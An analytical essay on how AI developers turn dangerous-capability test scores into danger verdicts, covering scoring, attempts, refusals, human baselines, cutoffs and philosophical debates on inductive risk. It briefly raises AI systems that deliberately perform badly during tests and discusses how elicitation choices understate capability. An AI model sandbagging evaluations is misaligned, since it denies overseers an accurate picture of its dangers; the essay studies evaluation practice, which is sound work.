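# How AI test scores become verdicts of danger: the choice of metric, comparison group and cutoff

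## What happens between a test score and a verdict of danger

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, mostly for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI (2026) still called that document the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

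The tests produce numbers, such as the share of questions a model answered correctly or its rank among human participants. The developer then has to announce a verdict, a yes or no on whether the model is above a named danger threshold. To get from the numbers to the verdict, someone has to decide how to score an attempt, how many attempts count, whom to compare the model with and how high a score is too high. Two teams with the same raw results could make these conversion choices differently and reach opposite verdicts.

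### The thresholds, and what follows from crossing one

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| High (biology and chemistry) | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
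| High (cyber) | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
| Critical (biology and chemistry) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, once connected to equipment, carry out the full engineering of a biological threat with no human involved |
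| Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage |
| CB-2 | Stand in for the scarce experts whose rarity is now the main barrier to novel weapons of catastrophic potential |

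OpenAI applies the same two levels to AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

These definitions already specify much of the comparison. In the footnotes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that CB-2 concerns events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model would substitute for experts who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. In the policy's example of a world without the model, the best AI dates from 2023. OpenAI instead measures help against the tools of 2021.

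The wording of a threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the year's policy changes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic acknowledged in the *Risk Report* that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, meaning that people do much better at a task with the model than without it, but still placed them below the new threshold. Under the old wording, that admission would have strongly supported a verdict of danger. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new text covers only substitution for experts and leaves out other routes to the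 same harm.

A High verdict requires OpenAI to have security controls in place while it develops the model and safeguards in place before it deploys it. A Critical verdict also requires safeguards during development, whatever the release plans, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI can still release a Critical model to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model it rated Critical, in cyber, which it released in September 2026. Before the release, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all of the model's work with tools, restricted internal use for an initial period and paused any work that did not comply.

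For a model at CB-1, Anthropic promises classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), access controls, and security against theft of the model. At CB-2 it would extend protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses. The most visible consequence for customers is restricted access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as one model. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Delay is rarer. Anthropic has committed in writing to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model above its separate threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

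### From one attempt to one verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report released with the model in September, has the numbers needed to follow the whole process from a test score to a verdict of danger.

The process begins with scoring a single attempt. In one automated biology test, the model produces answers for ten cases, and a grading program checks each against five criteria. Anthropic does not fully trust the program, which may fail some valid approaches and pass some answers that would not work in reality. Refusals also complicate scoring, because a refusal shows nothing about the model's ability but a simple count treats it as a failure. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, though even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. OpenAI also wants to test a version that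 rarely refuses on safety grounds.

The choice of model version is part of elicitation, which also includes the prompting, tools and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out a capability. Elicitation can matter more than every later step. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. When another team gave it better tools, it exploited 71% with a single attempt at each flaw and 100% with several.

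That last jump comes from counting attempts differently. Evaluators can report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. When attempts are scored on a scale rather than as pass or fail, evaluators can use the mean score or the best one. Anthropic sampled eight attempts from Mythos 5.1 at a task on biological sequences and compared the mean with two cutoffs, the higher of which was the best human participant's score. According to the card, the model scored above the 90th percentile of participants on the prediction half of the task, and one attempt beat the best participant. If Anthropic had used the best attempt instead of the mean, the model would have passed the higher cutoff.

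The verdict also depends on how a developer combines results within a test. Anthropic averages all trials on a set of virology questions with images, so strong answers make up for weak ones. On the ten-case test, however, even the lower of its two levels of concern requires a model to meet all five criteria in all ten cases. Mythos 5.1 did so in only one case. It also got full marks on two of the five criteria, so an average across criteria would have looked more worrying than "one in ten".

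A score means little without something to compare it with. The comparison is often a human baseline, which is the scores of a chosen group of people on the same test. Experts averaged 0.221 on the image questions, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. For the sequence task, the group was 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Another task had no human baseline, so Anthropic used an older specialised program as the reference.

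The cutoff is the score at which a result counts as a sign of danger. OpenAI calls its cutoffs indicative thresholds and fixes them beforehand. Anthropic used the experts' average for the image questions, the 75th percentile of participants for the lower sequence cutoff, and 0.80 for two long virology tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on those two tasks. With a cutoff of 0.85, only the 0.87 would have counted as a sign of danger.

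The last step is to combine the test results into a verdict, which takes judgement. Mythos 5.1 exceeded at least the lower cutoff on both of the automated tests that Anthropic ties to CB-2. Anthropic still declared the model below CB-2, because it considers such tests necessary but insufficient and gave great weight to the views of people who had worked with the model. Biology experts gave its uplift a median rating of 2 on a scale where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. Two chemists put the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it 0. Reviewers also reported few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. On CB-1, Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether a model passes, and it treated this one as though it had.

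OpenAI's procedure also ends in judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the scores and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. If no score crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is not High and end its review. It can also ask for deeper study. OpenAI calls the determination a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

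There is a case for weighing the results by judgment, since an individual grader can be unreliable. But outsiders then can't tell what result would have changed the verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was still below CB-2, but complained that the company gathers data and then decides by "vibes". He asked what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. The complaint seems fair, because fixing cutoffs in advance does little to constrain a developer that can weigh the results however it likes afterwards.

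### Two ways to be wrong

A verdict can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with high precision and high recall. Recall is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, so each miss lowers it. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, so each false alarm lowers it. With a given test, lowering the cutoff reduces misses but increases false alarms, so reducing both requires a better test.

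A high score is stronger evidence that a model is capable than a low score is that it is not dangerous, at least when the test resembles the real task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a success proves the model can do at least that much, whereas a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right tools or prompts. OpenAI agrees and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A high score can still lead to a false alarm, because real tasks may differ a lot from test tasks.

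A miss allows harm that safeguards would have prevented. False alarms also do harm, because safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks research on toxins would block some research of that kind. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. Those false positives were errors about what users were asking for, not about whether the model was dangerous, but they give an idea of how much legitimate work safeguards can block. If the model is in fact harmless, its users lose that work without being protected from anything.

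### Rudner's argument and the cost rule

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments", that nobody, however careful, can follow the evidence without weighing the consequences of being wrong. His premise is that scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so someone who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves a value judgement, whether or not the scientist notices making it.

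In Rudner's example, people want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient. They need much less to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because a mistake would do little harm. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Some critics replied that scientists can report a probability and let others decide whether to accept the claim.

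"Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2" is a hypothesis in Rudner's sense, and Anthropic says it holds this judgement with some uncertainty. Anthropic comes close to stating Rudner's conclusion in its treatment of CB-1. It was unsure and resolved the doubt "conservatively", which makes sense only if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

How much worse can go into a formula. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is dangerous. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, each counted as the damage over and above what a correct verdict would have brought. Declaring the model safe goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M. Declaring it dangerous goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The evaluator should declare danger when the first is larger:

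p × M > (1 − p) × F

Multiplying out the right side and collecting the terms in p gives p × (F + M) > F, and so

p > F / (F + M)

The cutoff depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the cutoff is 10%, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, the evaluator should declare danger at any probability above 1%. Conversely, a developer who declares danger only when at least 90% sure is acting as if a false alarm were 9 times as bad as a miss. If the probability that a model is above CB-2 were 5% (an invented figure), a verdict of "below" would be right only if a miss were less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

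M is the size of the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a missed model leads to one, because most people never try to build a weapon and some who try will fail even with a capable model. The rule also assumes only two options, but Anthropic found one in between when it left Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 and gave it wider safeguards than its weaker models. With some of the protection already in place, a miss does less damage and a false alarm adds less to the burden on users.

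The harder problem is that the rule requires a probability, but the tests produce scores. A cutoff of 0.80 agrees with the rule only if a model that scores 0.80 has a probability of exactly F / (F + M) of being dangerous, and that probability depends on how evaluators obtained the score. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% looked reassuring, but the same model could reach 71%. Taking the best of eight attempts instead of the mean raises the score without changing the model, so a cutoff that suits one method will be wrong for the other.

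## The view that evaluators should report and others should judge

If turning a score into a verdict means weighing harms, evaluators could publish only what they measured and how uncertain they are, and leave the verdict to whoever has to act on it. This view rests on the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that legitimate institutions should set collective goals in a democracy, and that a handful of experts would take over that role if they built their own goals into the findings. It also argues that people who rely on science in their private decisions would lose some of their autonomy.

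Both grounds seem to apply to AI testing. The staff who test a model often work for the company that wants to sell it, while a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company. Nobody elected the testers to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one danger.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Richard Jeffrey developed this view in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), a reply to Rudner. Rudner had argued that scientists accept hypotheses and therefore have to weigh how serious a mistake would be. Jeffrey replied that if accepting a hypothesis involves such weighing, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should only report how probable each one is given the evidence.

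His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Inspectors test a sample, find no active virus, and estimate the probability that the whole batch is clean. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to monkeys. The probability may be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so whether the inspectors accept or reject the batch, their verdict will be wrong for one of the two. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it gives the wrong answer to anyone with less at stake. If the inspectors report the probability instead, the physician and the veterinarian can each decide for themselves.

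The same conflict can arise over a single AI model. In an invented example, evaluators estimate a 5% probability that a model is above a danger threshold. If its developer offers it only to a few vetted laboratories and can withdraw access when something goes wrong, a miss might be 9 times as bad as a false alarm. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, it can never recall them, and a miss might be 99 times as bad. Under the cost rule, the developer should treat the model as dangerous if the probability is above 10% in the first case and above 1% in the second. At 5%, it should treat the model as dangerous only if it plans to publish the weights, so a single verdict from the evaluators would be wrong for one of the plans, while the probability is useful for both.

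Jeffrey knew that people must either act or not, even when their beliefs come in degrees. A skater who is fairly sure the ice will hold must still decide whether to skate on it. But whoever measured the ice doesn't have to make that decision.

Jeffrey also considered the statistician Abraham Wald's method for people who have no probabilities to start from, which is to choose the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic as a general policy because it treats nature as an opponent who always picks the worst case. The method also requires a figure for each possible loss, and those figures depend on what someone plans to do with the result. So an evaluator who uses it must still judge how harmful each outcome would be.

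Jeffrey acknowledged weaknesses in his own proposal. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and such a theory would be hard to use in practice even if someone had one. It also looks little like ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation. For AI, the most serious problem is that there is no good way to estimate the probability. Evaluators have no record of how often models with a given score turned out to be dangerous, whereas vaccine inspectors at least know how samples relate to batches. A figure such as 5% would therefore rest largely on opinion.

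### Acceptance without action

Isaac Levi argued in *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1960, reprinted in his 1984 collection) that scientists can accept hypotheses without letting their preferences influence the decision. As Audi (1982) reconstructs the argument in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, a person can accept a hypothesis without having any practical aim, so accepting it does not commit anyone to acting on it. Scientists still need a minimum probability for acceptance, but they can take it from the rules of inference they have committed themselves to, whatever they think of the possible harm.

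Audi illustrates the difference with Rudner's example of a drug that might be toxic. A scientist could accept that the drug is not toxic, believe the evidence only just supports this, and still oppose general use until there are more tests. She would be answering two questions: whether the hypothesis is scientifically acceptable and whether it is reasonable to act on it. In Audi's view, nothing in the example shows she needs a moral judgement to answer the first.

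This works for some of what AI evaluators do. A team can accept that a model has learned to solve a certain class of problem, and plan its next experiment accordingly, without deciding anything about release. It works badly for verdicts of danger, because developers have tied actions to them in advance, so accepting the hypothesis triggers the action. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards for a High model.

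According to Audi, Levi also left open in 1960 whether the rules of inference give every investigator the same minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis. AI testing has no agreed rule for how probable the claim "this model is below the threshold" must be before an evaluator may accept it. One careful team could require 90% and another 99%, and the obvious way to defend either choice is to cite the consequences of error.

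### Hedging until no doubt is left

Betz defends the separation without relying on probabilities. A scientist who can't establish a plain claim can weaken it until the evidence establishes it. She can give a range, say an outcome is possible, or put an uncertain assumption into an if-clause. She can also repeat the analysis with different models and different levels of statistical significance, and report all the results. Betz thinks a sufficiently hedged report is as certain as the claim that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia. People rely on such claims every day without asking what would happen if they were false, so no risk of error worth weighing remains.

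His main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge. Where scientists understand a process poorly, they can say so. As their knowledge improves, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, and with the best evidence, a probability or a full probability distribution.

Different parts of an AI test report would belong at different points on this scale. Evaluators can estimate a distribution for how often a model passes a fixed set of tasks with fixed tools. But they may know little more than the direction of the model's effect on the chance of an attack.

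For example, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a ten-case biology test. A hedged report could state that, with the prompts and tools described, the model met all five criteria in one case, according to a grading program that sometimes makes mistakes. Hardly anyone could dispute that, but readers still wouldn't know whether the model is dangerous.

### Where the weighing of errors comes back

Stamenkovic (2024) observes that in recent decades philosophers of science have clearly moved towards giving values more influence in every phase of research. Some of their objections to separating reporting from judging are much stronger than others.

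Rudner had foreseen the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so must again weigh the possible errors. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, although he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. His answer seems right for an ideal reasoner. Dressel argues in *Inductive risk* that a perfect scientist in an idealised Bayesian setting, where beliefs are probabilities, would not have to make such value judgements. A scientist can have a 5% degree of belief in a hypothesis without accepting any further claim about that degree of belief.

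Real evaluators have to write a number down, though, and a wrong number can do harm. If a team could defend any figure from 2% to 8%, and the report's users have a cutoff of 4%, the team settles the outcome by choosing which figure to print. It can avoid this by printing the whole range. The philosopher Heather Douglas objected in 2009 that someone still has to decide that the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this is a moral judgement too. Betz quotes her and replies that scientists can keep weakening the claim until the remaining doubt has no practical importance. His argument is the stronger one, as long as the weakened claim is still useful to somebody.

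A report hedged enough to be certain is often too vague to use. Ward and Creel, in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, doubt that scientists could make many general claims about climate change, new vaccines or child development with the certainty of "coal burns". To be that certain, a forecast of the change in average temperature over the next century might have to range from minus 5°C to plus 15°C, and no government could plan with it. They also cite Zeynep Pamuk's argument that making advice more neutral tends to make it more complicated, until non-experts can't follow it. Similarly, an evaluator who writes that a model may give some help to some attackers can hardly be wrong, but tells the reader almost nothing.

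Ward and Creel still want scientists to hedge in many cases, because when a government uses a scientific claim to justify a policy, the people under that policy should be able to assess the claim by standards they share. Hedging can help in AI testing too, since a critic who rejects a company's cutoff can still use a carefully qualified score.

Katie Steele's objection, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), revived Rudner's conclusion with a more general account of the form that scientific advice must take. An adviser may have a finely graded belief but have to report it on a coarser scale. If the scale has the steps low, moderate and high, and her belief lies near the border between low and moderate, she has to round. She risks a false alarm if she rounds up and a miss if she rounds down. Her belief already reflects the evidence, so she can't use the evidence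 to decide which way to round. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* makes a related argument against Betz, that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims.

Evaluators can meet this objection by publishing the finer figure if readers are able to use it. That doesn't work when the policy allows only two answers, "above the threshold" and "below the threshold", because someone has to round each borderline result to one or the other.

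Douglas's best-known objection concerns decisions made before anyone has a probability to report. In "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) she discussed research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. Pathologists had counted the tumours on slides of liver tissue from rats that ate dioxin, and others who later examined the same slides got different counts because some tissue is hard to classify. Counting every doubtful case as a tumour tends to overstate the danger and leaving them all out tends to understate it, so the pathologist's decisions already affect the data when a statistician starts work.

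As Betz recounts the case, the researchers also had to set a level of statistical significance and choose between a model in which small doses are harmless and one that extrapolates the harm in a straight line. Overestimating the harm would close useful businesses, and underestimating it would expose the public to a poison. Betz would have the researchers run both models, vary the significance level and give a range for the observations.

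That answer works well for the models and the significance levels, since anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. It works less well for the slides, because pathologists can report a range only for the cases they recognised as doubtful. Ward and Creel cite Rune Nyrup's argument that values influence countless scientific choices and that scientists themselves can't see many of them.

Graders who read an AI model's answers face the same problem as the pathologists. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), gives an invented example in which graders discuss every answer they disagree about and discard the ones they can't settle, which are 7% of the total. If the model got half of the remaining answers right, its score would be 50%. Including the discarded answers would lower the score to 46.5% if they were all wrong and raise it to 53.5% if they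 were all right. A careful team could publish all three numbers.

Outsiders would still have to trust the team about the other 93%. Rival toxicologists can ask to see the slides, but developers should not publish detailed answers about biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show such material to an independent body, for example a government institute, which then vouches for it in the report. This helps, but it leaves another small group of experts to judge the doubtful answers. Douglas's objection is therefore harder to meet in dangerous capability evaluations than in most of science.

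### What a full report would contain

The most direct way to follow Jeffrey's advice is to publish a curve showing the chance of success for different numbers of attempts, instead of a single number. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In a hundred attempts it is over 99%. Readers can find the figure for the attackers they worry about, whether those attackers get a single chance or can try a hundred times and recognise a success. Evaluators can draw further curves for larger computing budgets or better tools.

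Evaluators who publish a curve should also describe how they produced it. McCaslin and colleagues, who include researchers from the evaluation organisations METR and SecureBio, consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Readers can give a developer's report one point, half a point or zero on each criterion. For full marks, the developer has to state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how much computing power the model could use and how many times it ran the test. It also has to give a measure of uncertainty and describe the people in any human baseline.

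The standard assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could run a deeply flawed test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use the marks to judge whether a model is safe. They leave that judgement to readers, who can base it on the reported information.

One of their criteria would partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody could tell what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. The developer has to state what evidence would have overturned its conclusion and whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In an invented example, the developer promises to raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.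 Such a rule still contains a judgement about harm, since requiring two conditions instead of three would catch more of the dangerous models and raise more false alarms. But critics could see and dispute the rule before the results came in.

The standard's advice on summary figures involves the same judgement. McCaslin and colleagues let evaluators choose which statistics to report if they justify the choice, and expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases. They add that the maximum may deserve disproportionate weight because a single dangerous answer could have serious consequences. This is a reasonable argument based on the harm that could follow from missing a danger, and Rudner said scientists could not avoid arguments of this kind.

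Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind any claim that a model is safe. They name three for existing models:

- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- The test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full capabilities.

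They define the assumption about stand-ins exactly. Success at the test task must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, so a model that fails the test can't do the dangerous task either. If there is an unexpected second route to the harm, a model's failure on the test offers little reassurance. Claims about future models need seven more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear long enough before the danger for evaluators to catch them.

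Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models when the risk is misuse by people. Evaluators can consult experts on likely attackers and work with a version of the model that has had no safety training. They find it unclear how anyone could justify the assumptions for systems that cause harm on their own initiative. Such a system might find routes to harm that no human had considered, or deliberately perform badly during the test.

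A declared assumption works like the if-clauses that Betz recommends. The statement "If these three assumptions hold, the model lacks the capability" can be close to certain even when the assumptions are doubtful. The reader then has to judge whether all three hold. If each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%. To raise that to 95%, each would need a probability of about 98%. If an assumption fails, the model may still be harmless, but the test no longer gives good grounds for saying so.

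Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review developers' justifications for their assumptions. They suggest that regulation could forbid further development if the reviewers find the justifications inadequate, even when testing has revealed no danger. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed dangers. The proposal makes the assumptions public, as Betz would want, but experts would again decide how much doubt to tolerate. For high-risk systems the assumptions must hold with "very high probability", and somebody has to turn that phrase into a number. A legislature could set that number, and this would answer Betz's worry about democracy better than leaving it to a panel of reviewers.

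### What someone still has to choose

Even a full report covers only what the evaluators did. Readers cannot reweigh the results of a task that nobody ran. They also cannot predict with confidence how a model would score with a larger budget than the evaluators used, even if the evaluators disclose that budget. If the team that first tested GPT-4 Turbo had documented the model's low score in every detail, readers still could not have worked out how much another team's tools would raise it.

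When evaluators can run every variation, the number of results becomes a problem. Three ways of scoring, four budgets, two ways of treating refusals and three human comparison groups give 72 figures for one test. A developer with fifteen tests would have 1,080. Few people would read them all, so someone has to pick a headline figure.

Reporting many figures also carries the risk that each side will cite the one that suits it. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) argues that someone can almost always make a reasonable technical argument for a different method or for more data. Parties with a stake in the policy can nearly always find a qualified expert to make it. With 72 figures published, the company can cite the lowest and its critics the highest, both from the same report.

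The people who judge may work for the same company as the people who report. At OpenAI, an advisory group recommends and the leadership decides, which resembles Jeffrey's division of labour. This may protect the evaluators from some pressure, but it does not address Betz's democratic argument, because the people a missed danger would harm have no part in either step.

McCaslin and colleagues give invented examples that show how much can depend on the headline. One lists a model's scores under three sets of conditions. "Scaffolding" in these conditions means extra software that helps the model work through a task.

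| Conditions | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 68.8% |
| Extra scaffolding | 52.6% | 71.2% |
| Extra scaffolding, higher resource limits, best of five attempts | 63.7% | 81.9% |

In a separate example, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks the capability in question. If a developer used that cutoff for these scores, the mean under the first two sets of conditions would rule the capability out, but the mean under the third and the best scores under all three would not. Even if the developer published all six scores, with confidence intervals and a full account of the method, a reader who needed a yes or no would still have to pick one. A developer that names its headline figure before the test can't choose whichever figure suits it afterwards. If it also publishes the other figures alongside, outsiders who would weigh the errors differently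 can see what their own choice would have given.

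## Judging a model by its best results or by its usual results

Developers choose different headline figures partly because they disagree about what they need to know. Some want to know the most a model can do, because someone will eventually get it to perform at that level. Others want to know what it does dependably, because anyone who relies on it through a long project needs it to work repeatedly. Few people hold only one of these views, and Anthropic has acted on both at different times.

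### The case for the best results

In the first version of its scaling policy, from 2023, Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. It concluded that evaluators should test with close to the best elicitation methods they have, because otherwise they would underestimate what a malicious actor could get out of a stolen copy.

A thief could also retrain the copy. Anthropic thought that further training costing no more than 1% of the original training could almost certainly stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. It therefore wanted to measure all of the model's knowledge and abilities, including any that the released version would refuse to use.

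The policy also took into account that a model might improve after a test. Anthropic promised to test again every three months, to catch gains from better tools and further training. It set its tests to trigger somewhat below the level it was worried about, so it expected some early alarms. If Anthropic later found that a released model could pass tests the model had seemed to fail, it would stop supplying the model to new customers while it looked for serious risks.

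An early Anthropic rule applied similar reasoning to repeated attempts. Zach Stein-Perlman quotes it with approval in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). The rule counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". In one version, the model had to pass at least half of five tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours.

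The reason given for counting one success in ten tries is that it suggests the model already has most of the ability, and that better prompts or a little more training could make it succeed regularly, even if it is a poor assistant today. But ten tries can miss such a model. If its true success rate is exactly 10% and the tries are independent, the probability that it fails all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

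Some products already do the retrying for the customer. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a setting called gpt-5-thinking-pro, which uses extra computing in parallel on the same request. Users can approximate this by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model pick the best answer. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treated the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for the Pro setting, but it tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computing could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. Separate testing matters most when the ordinary model is already close to a threshold, because a small gain could then change the verdict.

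Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, accuses the companies of not trying hard enough to find their models' best results. Sometimes they don't give a model crucial tools. In other cases, the model stops too early or puts its answer in the wrong format, and the evaluators record a failure that a real user would have fixed.

Stein-Perlman's clearest example involves two models that are now very old, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got scores of 0.21 from Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from Sonnet 3.7. The evaluation organisation METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two teams' scores for that model was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that this is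 because Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He allows that there may be a good reason, but thinks the company should have explained it.

He also cites weak cyber tests by Meta, apparently the GPT-4 Turbo case that Barnett and Thiergart discuss. He thinks Meta was right that the model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but wrong to think its tests had ruled them out.

Stein-Perlman also objects that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although users often get many attempts or can easily pick the best of several outputs. When Google DeepMind recalculated one of its scores to allow several attempts, the score rose almost fivefold.

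These examples show that under-elicitation happened and could be large, but not how common it was, because Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked them. He argues that the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. His conclusion that reported capabilities are "substantially" weaker than the real ones therefore goes further than his evidence. He was also writing about the models of 2024 and 2025. But if a company doesn't describe its elicitation, outsiders have no reason to assume it was good.

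### How to score a refusal

Refusals create the same problem within a single test. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up through hands-on work. The 80% cutoff came from a group of experts. Astra scored 63.33%, but its score rose to 90.00% when OpenAI counted every question the model refused or deliberately didn't answer in full as a success.

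On a 60-question test, those percentages are 38 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. The cutoff is 48 right answers, so Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 questions right to reach it.

The scores don't show how many of the 16 refused questions Astra would have got right. Each question had four options, so random guessing would have added about 4 correct answers, for a total of 42, or 70%. Astra was right on 86% of the 44 questions it answered. At that rate, it would have got about 14 of the other 16 right and scored 86% overall. The result is above the cutoff if Astra knows roughly as much about the questions it refused as about the others, but it could be below if the questions that trigger refusals are also much harder.

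OpenAI made the same adjustment on the three other tests it uses for the High threshold in biology.

| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

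The adjustment changed only the tacit-knowledge result, raising the number of tests on which Astra was above the cutoff from two to three out of four. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and the one on unpublished protocols, because both may now be too easy for their scores to be informative.

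Adjusting the scores for refusals makes sense because, if refusals counted as failures, a developer could lower a model's danger score just by training it to refuse more, even though the ability would still be there for anyone who found a way around the refusals. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large changes in reported scores mostly to safety training rather than to changes in ability.

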